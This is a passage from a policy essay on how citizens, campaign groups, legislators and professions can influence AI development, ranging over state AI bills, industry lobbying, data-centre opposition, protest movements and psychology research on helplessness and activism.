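Companies could make this much easier to judge by publishing which outside advice they took and which they didn't, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Publishing those two lists took OpenAI very little effort. If every frontier AI company did the same after each outside review, donors could see which evaluators companies listen to, and legislators could ask why a company had rejected certain advice.

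## Citizens, professions and campaign groups

Outside evaluators have persuaded AI companies to improve their tests, but a government could order a company to stop training a model. Democratic governments answer to voters, and most voters seem to want more caution. Wiblin argues that the public could therefore have more influence over AI than AI companies do.

### Why worried voters haven't changed much

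According to Wiblin, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want their governments to prioritize careful development, even if that shrinks America's lead over China. But people consider AI less important than other issues. Politicians fear public opinion, especially that voters will blame them for a disaster if they ignored warnings about it. So Wiblin thinks a good outcome would be much more likely if AI mattered more to voters and politicians knew it.

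Wiblin lists seven projects for people who can't work on AI risk full time, and suggests picking one and starting this week. The first is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, because people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. The second is to post about AI on social media. Wiblin says somebody is funding bot farms that make opposition to regulation look more popular than it is, and that there are too few AI professionals to correct that impression. The third is to write to, call and visit elected representatives.

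Political outcomes can depend on how much voters care about an issue (its salience), as well as on which side most of them support. In 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks for all gun buyers, but the Senate still rejected a bill to expand them. The bill's opponents were far fewer, but many of them would vote on that issue alone.

Fear of blame is a less reliable motive than Wiblin suggests, because voters can blame a politician for several different things. A president who restricts AI may worry about being blamed if China pulls ahead or the stock market falls. And if the voters who care a lot about AI are mostly angry about electricity bills or chatbots that harm children, a government could satisfy them without affecting the next frontier model.

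Even so, the effort could be worthwhile. Suppose a million people could together raise the chance that AI becomes a top issue in the United States by 10 percentage points, and that the government would be 20 points more likely to stop the race if AI were a top issue. They would then raise the chance of stopping it by two points, or an average of 1 in 50 million each. That is similar to the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election, and telling your friends about AI takes about as long as voting.

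### Would one government be enough?

Wiblin's most ambitious claim is that the American government could stop the race towards superintelligence without much difficulty if this were its top priority. The government could plausibly do this physically, because it can find the data centres and most of the companies that own them are American.

Wiblin thinks a treaty would be much easier to reach if China also considered the race too dangerous. If it didn't, he suggests the United States could show Chinese officials the evidence that had changed American minds, offer concessions such as looser controls on chip exports, or threaten to resume the race and win. As a last resort, it could sabotage Chinese projects, which Wiblin thinks American hackers have probably already infiltrated.

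Some of these would undermine the others. A threat to resume racing is credible only if American companies stay ready to race, which would make China doubt that they had stopped. Selling China more chips would help it continue if talks broke down. Sabotage might gain time, but it would give China a reason to hide its data centres and distrust any treaty. The United States also can't control the chip supply alone, since the key factories are in Taiwan and South Korea and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands.

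A halt would also have to last. Congress, the courts or the next president could reverse it, and researchers could keep finding better training methods in the meantime. A change of mind by the US government alone would probably be enough to slow frontier AI development substantially, but not to stop superintelligence for good. Slowing it would still be a very large effect for a campaign to have.

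Wiblin thinks people in other countries can also have influence. A medium-sized country could declare self-improving AI a national emergency, which might make it easier for larger governments to treat the danger as a priority, though nobody has tested this yet.

### Data centres and local consent

A town council can refuse permission for a data centre, although it can't stop the AI race. According to Computer Weekly, residents complain that data centres are noisy, strain water and electricity supplies, and receive generous tax breaks while offering few permanent jobs.

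Local opponents of data centres have often won. Heatmap, an American energy news site, counted at least 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, compared with six in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough to run 3.4 million Nvidia H100s, or a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, estimated that campaigners blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

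A cancelled project may also reappear nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer decided to build it outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. Two months later Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area. Microsoft soon won approval to expand its huge campus in a neighbouring village.

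So far, local opposition seems to have influenced where companies build data centres, and how much water they use, more than how much they build. Nobody has followed every cancelled project to see where the investment went, but Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity use rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%.

If opposition to data centres did make computing power scarce, universities and small firms might run short before frontier AI companies, which can usually outbid them for whatever capacity remains. Someone who opposes a data centre to protect the local river has a good chance of succeeding, but preventing superintelligence this way would depend on thousands of other towns refusing data centres too.

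Residents can also win concessions before a project is cancelled. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. Critics objected to its plans for people's data and to corporate control of public space. In 2019 the public agency in charge limited the project to 12 acres, not the roughly 190 the company had wanted, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned it in 2020. Computer Weekly treats this as a rare success for community resistance. But the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the smaller site is better evidence of the campaigners' influence than the cancellation.

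### Three state bills

Campaigners who want to influence the models themselves have had the most success in American state legislatures. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 when she was 15, co-sponsored both California bills described below.

| Bill | Main requirements | What happened |
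|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, outside audits, a way to shut models down, and liability for catastrophes | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The governor signed a weaker version than legislators had passed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

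SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Encode sponsored the bill with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a small research and campaign organisation in San Francisco, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

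The vetoed bill still influenced later legislation. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would consult experts on AI, and their report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to shape SB 53, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. He might have signed some AI law eventually without Encode and its allies, but he probably wouldn't have asked for that report in 2024 if the legislature hadn't passed SB 1047.

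New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only after legislators accepted changes that removed the ban, reduced the fines and brought the law closer to California's. Campaigners in both states got companies to disclose more, but failed to get a rule that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

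The fines are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law's value depends more on what it makes public. A company can weaken its safety framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so journalists and legislators can question them.

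State AI laws are vulnerable to federal action. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing them for ten years. Child safety groups, musicians, state officials from both parties and AI safety campaigners all objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. A president can't repeal state laws by decree, so Computer Weekly overstates the order's effect when it describes it as blocking states from regulating AI.

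### What the industry spends

Companies' lobbying reports usually cover many bills at once, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much they spent against these three. Their election spending is easier to see. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Meta has committed about $65 million to state elections, some of it through a California fund that Computer Weekly says will target legislators who are serious about regulating AI.

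The first target that Leading the Future announced was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had introduced the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other politicians who sponsor AI bills now have to consider whether they will face millions of dollars of hostile advertising, a more immediate threat than blame for a future disaster. However, an attack like this also publicizes a law that few voters had heard of, so it may lead voters to pay more attention to AI.

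The industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That helps to balance the spending, but it means some of the most effective political support for regulation comes from a company that would itself be regulated.

Small groups also face legal pressure. In 2025, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, OpenAI served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Encode denied taking money from Musk and said the demand was meant to intimidate it. Whatever OpenAI's motive, answering a subpoena is a much greater burden for a group with a handful of staff than sending one is for OpenAI.

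### What 140,000 messages can do

MicroCommit is a website that gives volunteers small tasks, such as emailing a representative. Torchbearer Community, which built it, reports in *Our impact* more than 1,500 users, 140,000 messages to lawmakers sent together with the campaign group ControlAI, and dozens of meetings with politicians. These figures measure effort and don't include any vote or decision that a lawmaker changed.

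Some experimental evidence suggests that constituents can change legislators' votes by contacting them. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan state legislators in support of a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That is a large effect for a phone call, but few people were lobbying against the bill. A legislator who hears from an AI company's lobbyists every week has more reasons to ignore a constituent.

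The type of contact probably matters as well. Wiblin says representatives take personal contact seriously when it obviously took effort. If so, ten people who each visit a representative may achieve more than a thousand who send the same email, and a website that makes messages easier to send may make each one less persuasive.

A public commitment is better evidence of influence than a message, but weaker evidence than a vote. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026 more than 70 pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Politicians risk little by signing a letter, but campaigners can return to the signatories when there is a bill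 to vote on.

### The London marches

The campaign group PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI until effective rules are in place. Its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, drew only two people, one of them told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that about 1,000 people joined PauseAI's largest rally so far, on 21 November, though this may be the organisers' own estimate.

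*One year of PauseAI UK* suggests that protests could keep doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to open talks on a global pause. Protests grew faster than that when they went from 300 to 1,000 people in less than nine months, doubling about every five months. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or just over four years at the faster rate and almost six at the slower one. A commenter on the post points out that the number of committed volunteers would have to grow too. Five to ten people now give several hours a week, and reaching 10,000 would take about six years if their number doubled every seven months.

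Two marches are too few to support a forecast, and the movement seems to grow in bursts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. But only about two dozen people came to a protest outside a technology conference in San Francisco that same month (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

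Nine days after the November march, Burnham said nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027.

Despite the timing, the evidence suggests that the march didn't prompt the Prime Minister's concern. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, and doesn't mention protest. Burnham's G20 plan was also public by 23 September, two months before the march (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

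Campaigners may have had more influence in mid-September, when parliamentarians were pressing Burnham and PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street. But by then the media were widely covering Coxon's warning and AI agents' reported hacking of companies, and that news could have alarmed the protesters and the prime minister separately.

Burnham's announcement also contained no law limiting what AI companies may build. In August the government had said it might regulate if voluntary measures failed (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In October it was still struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). AI has clearly become more important to the British government, but this hasn't yet led to a rule.

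On 5 December hundreds of people marched again, this time behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). The environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull The Plug. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complains about misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation, but not for a pause.

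Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* treats this variety of motives as both a challenge and an opportunity. A broad coalition can bring more people to protests. But a minister could satisfy many of its members with a copyright law and limits on water use, and those who fear human extinction would have gained only experience in campaigning.

These groups have very little money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, roughly a thousandth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that donors have neglected grassroots campaigns compared with other AI safety work. Gates used to run one and so isn't neutral, but the claim fits the shortage of advocacy funding that closed the Center for AI Policy. Volunteers make up for some of the shortfall. One, Laiba Rehman, has put an astrophysics degree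 on hold to campaign, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

### Mathematicians and computer scientists

Members of a profession can try to influence AI companies, or they can change the rules of their own institutions. In 2026 mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists tried both.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians want to solve a problem mainly because they expect to understand something new along the way. If a machine solves it with a proof that nobody understands, much of that benefit may be lost.

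It would be hard to find 25 people with more standing in mathematics, but the companies carried on, and on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The companies would like mathematicians' approval, but the medallists could not stop the release, because famous problems are public and a computer can check many of the proofs.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had an easier task because they decide which papers to accept. Their committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, it limited each author to five submissions, made every submission public under its authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

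Despite the rules, STOC had 1,665 submissions by November, compared with about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. There might have been more without the limit, and the videos should make it harder to submit work that no author understands. If the experiment fails, the committee can try something else next year without needing OpenAI's permission.

Rules like these help a profession adapt to AI but barely affect how companies develop it. A profession has more influence when companies need its members' work. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making screenwriters use it. The contract changed how some very large customers could use AI, but it didn't slow any AI company down.

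Workers who train AI models are more directly connected to the companies but usually have much less bargaining power. In February 2025, 339 Kenyan workers who label data for AI systems founded the Data Labelers Association to seek better pay and recognition. Most such workers are contractors whose tasks a company can move to another country, so the association would probably need members in several countries before a strike could hurt the company.

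People outside the professions that have a say over AI may still use a school, library or council that buys it. Daly proposes that public bodies publish a plain account of each AI contract before signing it, including who can use the data and who can suspend the system. The public bodies would then give people time to object and explain which objections changed the contract. A parent could make this request to a school board next month, and would find out whether it had worked.

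Refusing to use AI as an individual is harder. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, urges people to use their power as consumers, but also reports a British survey in which 70% said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. A boycott can't do much about software an employer has installed. The researcher Blair Attard-Frost, cited in Computer Weekly, says opting out only challenges corporate and government control of AI when it is part of a wider, organised effort.

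### How campaigns can backfire

A campaign that makes AI more important to voters could also make it more partisan. Climate change, for example, became a much higher priority for American Democrats while many Republicans came to see it as the other side's cause. AI hasn't divided the parties in this way yet. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote and the opposition to data centres both crossed party lines.

Campaigners could drive away potential supporters without meaning to. The sign-up form for the December march in London lets people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. That may help recruit people on the left, but a conservative who is frightened of superintelligence might stay at home. Sabotage would be much worse, since the American protests of the 1960s suggest that violence can drive voters to the other side. Computer Weekly notes that anarchists in Berlin cited AI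 when they attacked the city's energy infrastructure.

Another objection is that restrictions move AI development somewhere less careful. This is a serious problem for local campaigns, as the residents of Tucson discovered, and it would be a problem for a national halt that China didn't join. The objection is weaker against laws like SB 53, because a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have to comply to offer its models in California. Few companies would give up the California market to avoid publishing a safety framework.

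There is more evidence for the objection that campaigns produce only symbolic laws. Both governors removed or rejected the strongest requirements, and a politician who has signed an AI law can tell worried voters that the problem is under control. If voters believe this, the law will have made them less concerned about AI while doing little to reduce the danger.

But weak laws can also lead to stronger ones. Before SB 53, American legislators had to rely mostly on what AI companies chose to tell them about dangerous incidents. Companies must now report these incidents to California, and a legislator who wants a tougher bill can cite the reports. Campaigners can make stronger laws more likely by judging a bill on what it would force companies to do, and by continuing to press legislators after it is signed.

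## How powerless people feel, and whether acting helps

Campaigners can keep pressing legislators only if enough people think it is worth the trouble, but many people feel they have little say over AI even in their own lives. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how much control they had over the use of AI in their lives. Only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not much or none (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Most (61%) wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, and only 17% were comfortable with what they had.

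These answers don't show how many people think they can't influence the AI transition, because Pew asked about control over AI in people's own lives. Someone who can't stop their bank from using AI to assess their loan may still be able to help change lending law. But people who feel unable to keep AI out of their own lives probably don't feel much more able to influence the companies that build it.

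Most Americans also doubt that the government or companies will handle AI well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly.

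Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, and many people were probably judging the president as much as the government's ability to regulate AI.

Surveys in Europe have asked about control less directly. In the British one, for example, most people said they would find it hard or impossible to avoid AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who answered without first reading a political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

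Powerful people want more control too. FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think tank's summary of polling, reports that 86% of the business owners and senior executives surveyed thought full control of the AI systems they use should be a priority. That concern is different from the fear that AI will escape human control, which worried voters less than economic disruption did. An executive who wants to own a model and a worker who wants to keep a job can both ask for more control but disagree about policy.

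### Decision makers who feel able to change things

For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues sent questionnaires to 12 decision makers in North America and Europe, including a senator, a rabbi, a business executive and the scientific director of a research institute. Most felt able to make changes in their organisations, even ones as traditional as a national senate. A few felt less powerful. One policymaker reported minimal influence, and the senator reported little influence over colleagues.

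This is very weak evidence about how power affects people's beliefs. Mackenzie and colleagues chose the 12 because they already had considerable power, and didn't compare them with people who lacked it. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to anyone else. Even if powerful people do feel more effective, power may have made them confident, or confidence may have helped them gain power.

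Almost all the respondents said that people affected by their work could contact them, but Mackenzie and colleagues thought the general public couldn't reach most of them. Decision makers may therefore think they are listening while outsiders feel shut out. The scientific director, who had held the post for more than ten years, worried that "we collectively race forward" without knowing how to control AI smarter than people, so even someone who runs an important institute can feel unable to change the direction of the field.

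### What predictions about jobs do to political engagement

Predictions about AI that make people feel powerless could discourage the political activity that might give them some influence. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) looked for this effect in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More people thought AI replaces human work than thought it creates new work. Those who expected replacement were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after accounting for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

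A survey can't show which came first, since people already disillusioned with politics may also expect AI to turn out badly. So Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others read that it would create jobs. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. Granulo and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 400 Americans, so the result has held up in larger samples.

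The effect may still be small. If each experiment divided its participants equally, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between the groups would count as statistically significant. A change that small would move a typical person past just four or five of every hundred others. The experiments also compared the two predictions only with each other, so we can't tell whether the gloomy one discouraged people or the hopeful one encouraged them.

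In the University of Vienna's announcement of the study, Granulo suggests that people's beliefs could change if they heard that democratic choices can shape AI's course. This is plausible, but the experiments tested predictions about jobs, not that message. They also didn't test why the predictions had an effect. Possible reasons include a feeling of powerlessness and anger at politicians for letting the predicted changes happen.

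Battiston and colleagues ran a larger experiment that did include a neutral comparison. They randomly assigned 11,418 people to read a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or no statement. They asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

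| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise. That conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no such effect. The effects of the other two were also small. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. If people who said they would sign were equally likely to do so whichever statement they had read, the balanced statement would have reduced the number of signatures by about two per thousand readers. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views.

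In one study, reading that AI will replace workers made people less willing to engage than reading that it will create jobs. In the other, a pessimistic statement made people more supportive of government action and no less willing to sign a petition. Both results can be right, because people can want politicians to act without expecting to have any part in it themselves. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* similarly found that the 37.5% of respondents who thought AI would replace workers' skills and harm the economy tended to favour taxing and regulating AI.

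The content of the messages may also matter. The pessimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' study promised to protect workers, so participants read about a remedy along with the danger. Writers who warn that people will lose influence as AI replaces their labour might also offer a remedy, since a warning alone could lead some readers to give up the influence they still have.

### Learned helplessness and its revision

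Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, who helped create the well-known theory of learned helplessness to explain why people give up, now think they had an important part of it backwards. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how the two developed the idea in the 1960s.

Seligman and Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end the shocks by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to jump, as did those that had received none. Dogs that had been unable to end them generally failed to learn.

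The two shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference had to come from control. Seligman and Maier defined control by comparing the chance of relief if the animal acts with the chance of relief if it doesn't. If these are equal for everything the animal could do, it has no control. Counterfactual influence depends on much the same comparison.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that their actions were useless and expected the same in the new box. They called this learned helplessness. Other researchers found similar effects in people, using loud noises and unsolvable anagrams. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of this research, describes how people whose efforts have repeatedly failed may judge further effort pointless even when it would work.

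The effect wore off after two or three days, which was a problem for the theory that the animal had learned a lasting lesson. Later experiments, mostly on male rats, suggested instead that prolonged stress activates cells in the brainstem that release the chemical serotonin, which makes the animal passive and more fearful. Blocking the cells' activity prevented uncontrollable shocks from having these effects, and activating the cells with drugs made rats behave as if they had received shocks.

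If a rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, a region at the front of its brain detects that it has control and calms cells in the brainstem. Baratta and colleagues therefore think that passivity is the default response to prolonged stress, and that animals learn that they have control. This learning can protect them later, since animals that first experienced shocks they could end were much less affected by uncontrollable ones.

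If people respond in the same way, someone who reads frightening news about AI every day might become passive without concluding that nothing can be done. An early success, even a small one, might protect them. But reading the news is very different from receiving electric shocks. A rat that turns a wheel gets relief at once, while a campaigner may wait years to find out whether a law passes and may never learn whether their own letter mattered.

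The dogs in the learned helplessness experiments were mistaken, because they could have escaped the shocks by jumping. Someone who believes they can't personally stop the next frontier model is almost certainly right. They are suffering from learned helplessness only if they also give up on things they could change, such as how their own school or hospital uses AI.

### Confidence in oneself and in a group

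Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what a situation requires. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1982) reports that people performed better and were less emotionally agitated when researchers raised their self-efficacy in experiments. So confidence can help cause success as well as result from it.

People can lack confidence for different reasons. Someone who has never met a legislator may worry about saying something foolish, and could overcome this by practising with a friend. Someone else may speak fluently but think legislators ignore their constituents. Practice wouldn't help that person, but evidence like the experiment on phone calls in Michigan might.

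Collective efficacy is a group's belief that it can reach its goals by acting together. For a problem as large as AI, it is probably more important than self-efficacy, because nobody could reasonably believe they will get an international treaty on their own. In studies of sports teams, companies and neighbourhoods, groups with more collective efficacy tried harder, persisted longer after setbacks and achieved more. Some of this pattern arises because success makes groups confident, but several researchers changed groups' confidence experimentally instead of just measuring it.

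Collective efficacy can affect people's tactics too. People who believe in collective action and trust their government tend to use conventional politics, while those who believe in it but distrust the government are more likely to favour confrontation. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. If they became more confident in collective action, they might hold more protests rather than send more letters to Congress.

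### A year in the life of climate activists

The closest evidence on whether acting relieves distress comes from research on climate change, another danger that no individual can prevent. In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 three times, six months apart. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers, and the other 90 formed a comparison group.

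The activists and volunteers began with higher wellbeing than the comparison group, but also more distress about the climate and more disruption to their daily lives because of it. The table shows how the two groups differed later, after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score and for factors such as age and income. A positive number means the active group scored higher.

| Measure | After six months | After twelve months |
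|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +5.6 | +2.2 |
| Depression and anxiety symptoms | −3.7 | No clear difference |
| Social connection | +6.4 | No clear difference |
| Hope about the climate | +11.1 | No clear difference |
| Distress about the climate | +5.4 | No clear difference |
| Disruption to daily life from climate worries | No clear difference | −5.5 |

After six months, the active group felt better in general but worse about the climate. People can enjoy the company of other campaigners and find the work meaningful while learning more about a problem that frightens them. Between six and twelve months, the active group's climate distress fell relative to the comparison group's. By the end, their worries disrupted their lives less than expected from their starting scores.

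The gain in wellbeing after a year was less than half the gain at six months, though Thompson and colleagues describe it as sustained. The table reports 12 of the 28 comparisons the researchers made across seven measures. Even if acting had no effect on any measure, one or two of the 28 would probably look statistically significant by chance. The six-month gains in wellbeing, connection and hope are too strong to explain this way, but the twelve-month gain in wellbeing only just reached the usual standard for significance and could well be due to chance.

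Social connection accounted for only about 13% of the gain in wellbeing. Hope may have accounted for a similar share, but that estimate is less certain. Taking action was associated with lower climate distress overall, but its effects through connection and hope increased distress. Perhaps people who grow close to other campaigners talk about the climate more often, so they find it harder to put out of their minds.

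The researchers also ran discussion groups. Young people who weren't involved often felt powerless, and one said, "I feel like I can't do anything to help." Some had lost interest as a result. Those who weren't involved also mentioned practical obstacles, such as lack of money or time, not knowing what to do, and not knowing anyone who took part. An invitation from a friend could remove several of these obstacles without changing anyone's beliefs about how much power they have.

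### Studies that found more distress

Other research seems to show that collective action is bad for people. Thomson and Roach (2023), in *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, surveyed 327 Canadians, mostly university students. They measured correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. People who took more collective action tended to have more symptoms of depression (0.29), anxiety (0.27) and stress (0.27). Individual action, such as repairing things instead of replacing them, had almost no relationship with any of the three.

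*Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* similarly reports that the more active young people had more confidence in themselves and in collective action, but also worried more about the climate and had worse mental health. This suggests that confidence doesn't always protect people from distress.

A randomised trial avoids the problem that active people may differ from everyone else to begin with. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,039 American teenagers to watch one of three videos, each under two minutes long with the same 16-year-old actor. In one, she described getting the mayor to add bicycle lanes and said young people could make a difference. In another she was defeatist, and in the third she talked about a favourite book.

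Teenagers who watched the encouraging video became more hopeful and felt more able to help than those who watched either of the other videos. But it didn't reduce their anxiety about the climate or increase their intention to do anything about it.

The trial tested how teenagers are affected by watching somebody else describe taking action, and taking action themselves may affect them very differently. Watching a video doesn't give them new friends or the experience of persuading a mayor. Benoit and colleagues also measured the effects only immediately after viewing, and suggest that repeated videos might do more.

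### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from self-selection, because frightened people are more likely to join a campaign. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in the UK with more climate anxiety were more likely to engage in activism.

This can make a helpful activity look harmful. Suppose 100 people are very anxious about the climate and 100 are calm. Half of the anxious people join a campaign, which lowers their average depression score from 11 to 9, while the other half stay at 11. Ten calm people also join, and all the calm people score 4 whether they join or not. The 60 campaigners then average about 8.2, compared with 6.5 for the other 140 people, even though campaigning helped most of those who joined and harmed nobody.

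Thomson and Roach's results fit this explanation fairly well. Climate anxiety correlated with both collective action (0.45) and depression (0.46). Collective action and depression had a correlation of 0.29, but these figures imply that it would fall to about 0.1 among people with the same level of climate anxiety. However, if campaigning had itself made people more anxious about the climate, this calculation would understate the harm from campaigning.

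Benoit and colleagues cite a survey by Schwartz and others in which climate anxiety was less strongly linked to depression among people who took part in collective action. Individual action didn't weaken the link. This suggests that joining a group may help anxious people cope, although those who were coping better may have had more energy to join.

Burnout can bias the results the other way. Only 127 of Thompson and colleagues' 241 participants completed the final survey. The researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left, but they could base the weights only on answers given at the start. If some activists left because the cause had exhausted them, the results would make activism look healthier than it is. The activists and volunteers had also been active before the study began, so the sample left out people who had tried activism or volunteering and quickly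 given up.

*Climate distress and social identity* (Williams, 2023), which discusses how therapists can help people with climate distress, warns that collective action can bring hopelessness and burnout as well as support. Campaigners may also face ridicule or exclusion, and people tend to view environmentalists who protest more negatively than those who recycle at home.

The type of action and its timing matter too. In Thompson and colleagues' study, the rise in climate distress after six months came from activists and not from people who volunteered on local environmental projects. The survey took place in the summer of what was then the hottest year on record, when some British climate activists were facing long prison sentences. The activists might have been less distressed in a quieter year.

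### How far this applies to AI

Some of the benefits of climate action may not carry over to AI. Environmental volunteers often work outdoors, and the participants in Thompson and colleagues' discussions valued their connection to nature. Someone who emails legislators about AI from home is usually indoors and alone. Helping to organise a march may provide more of the social benefit, though Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that company explains only a small part of the improvement in wellbeing.

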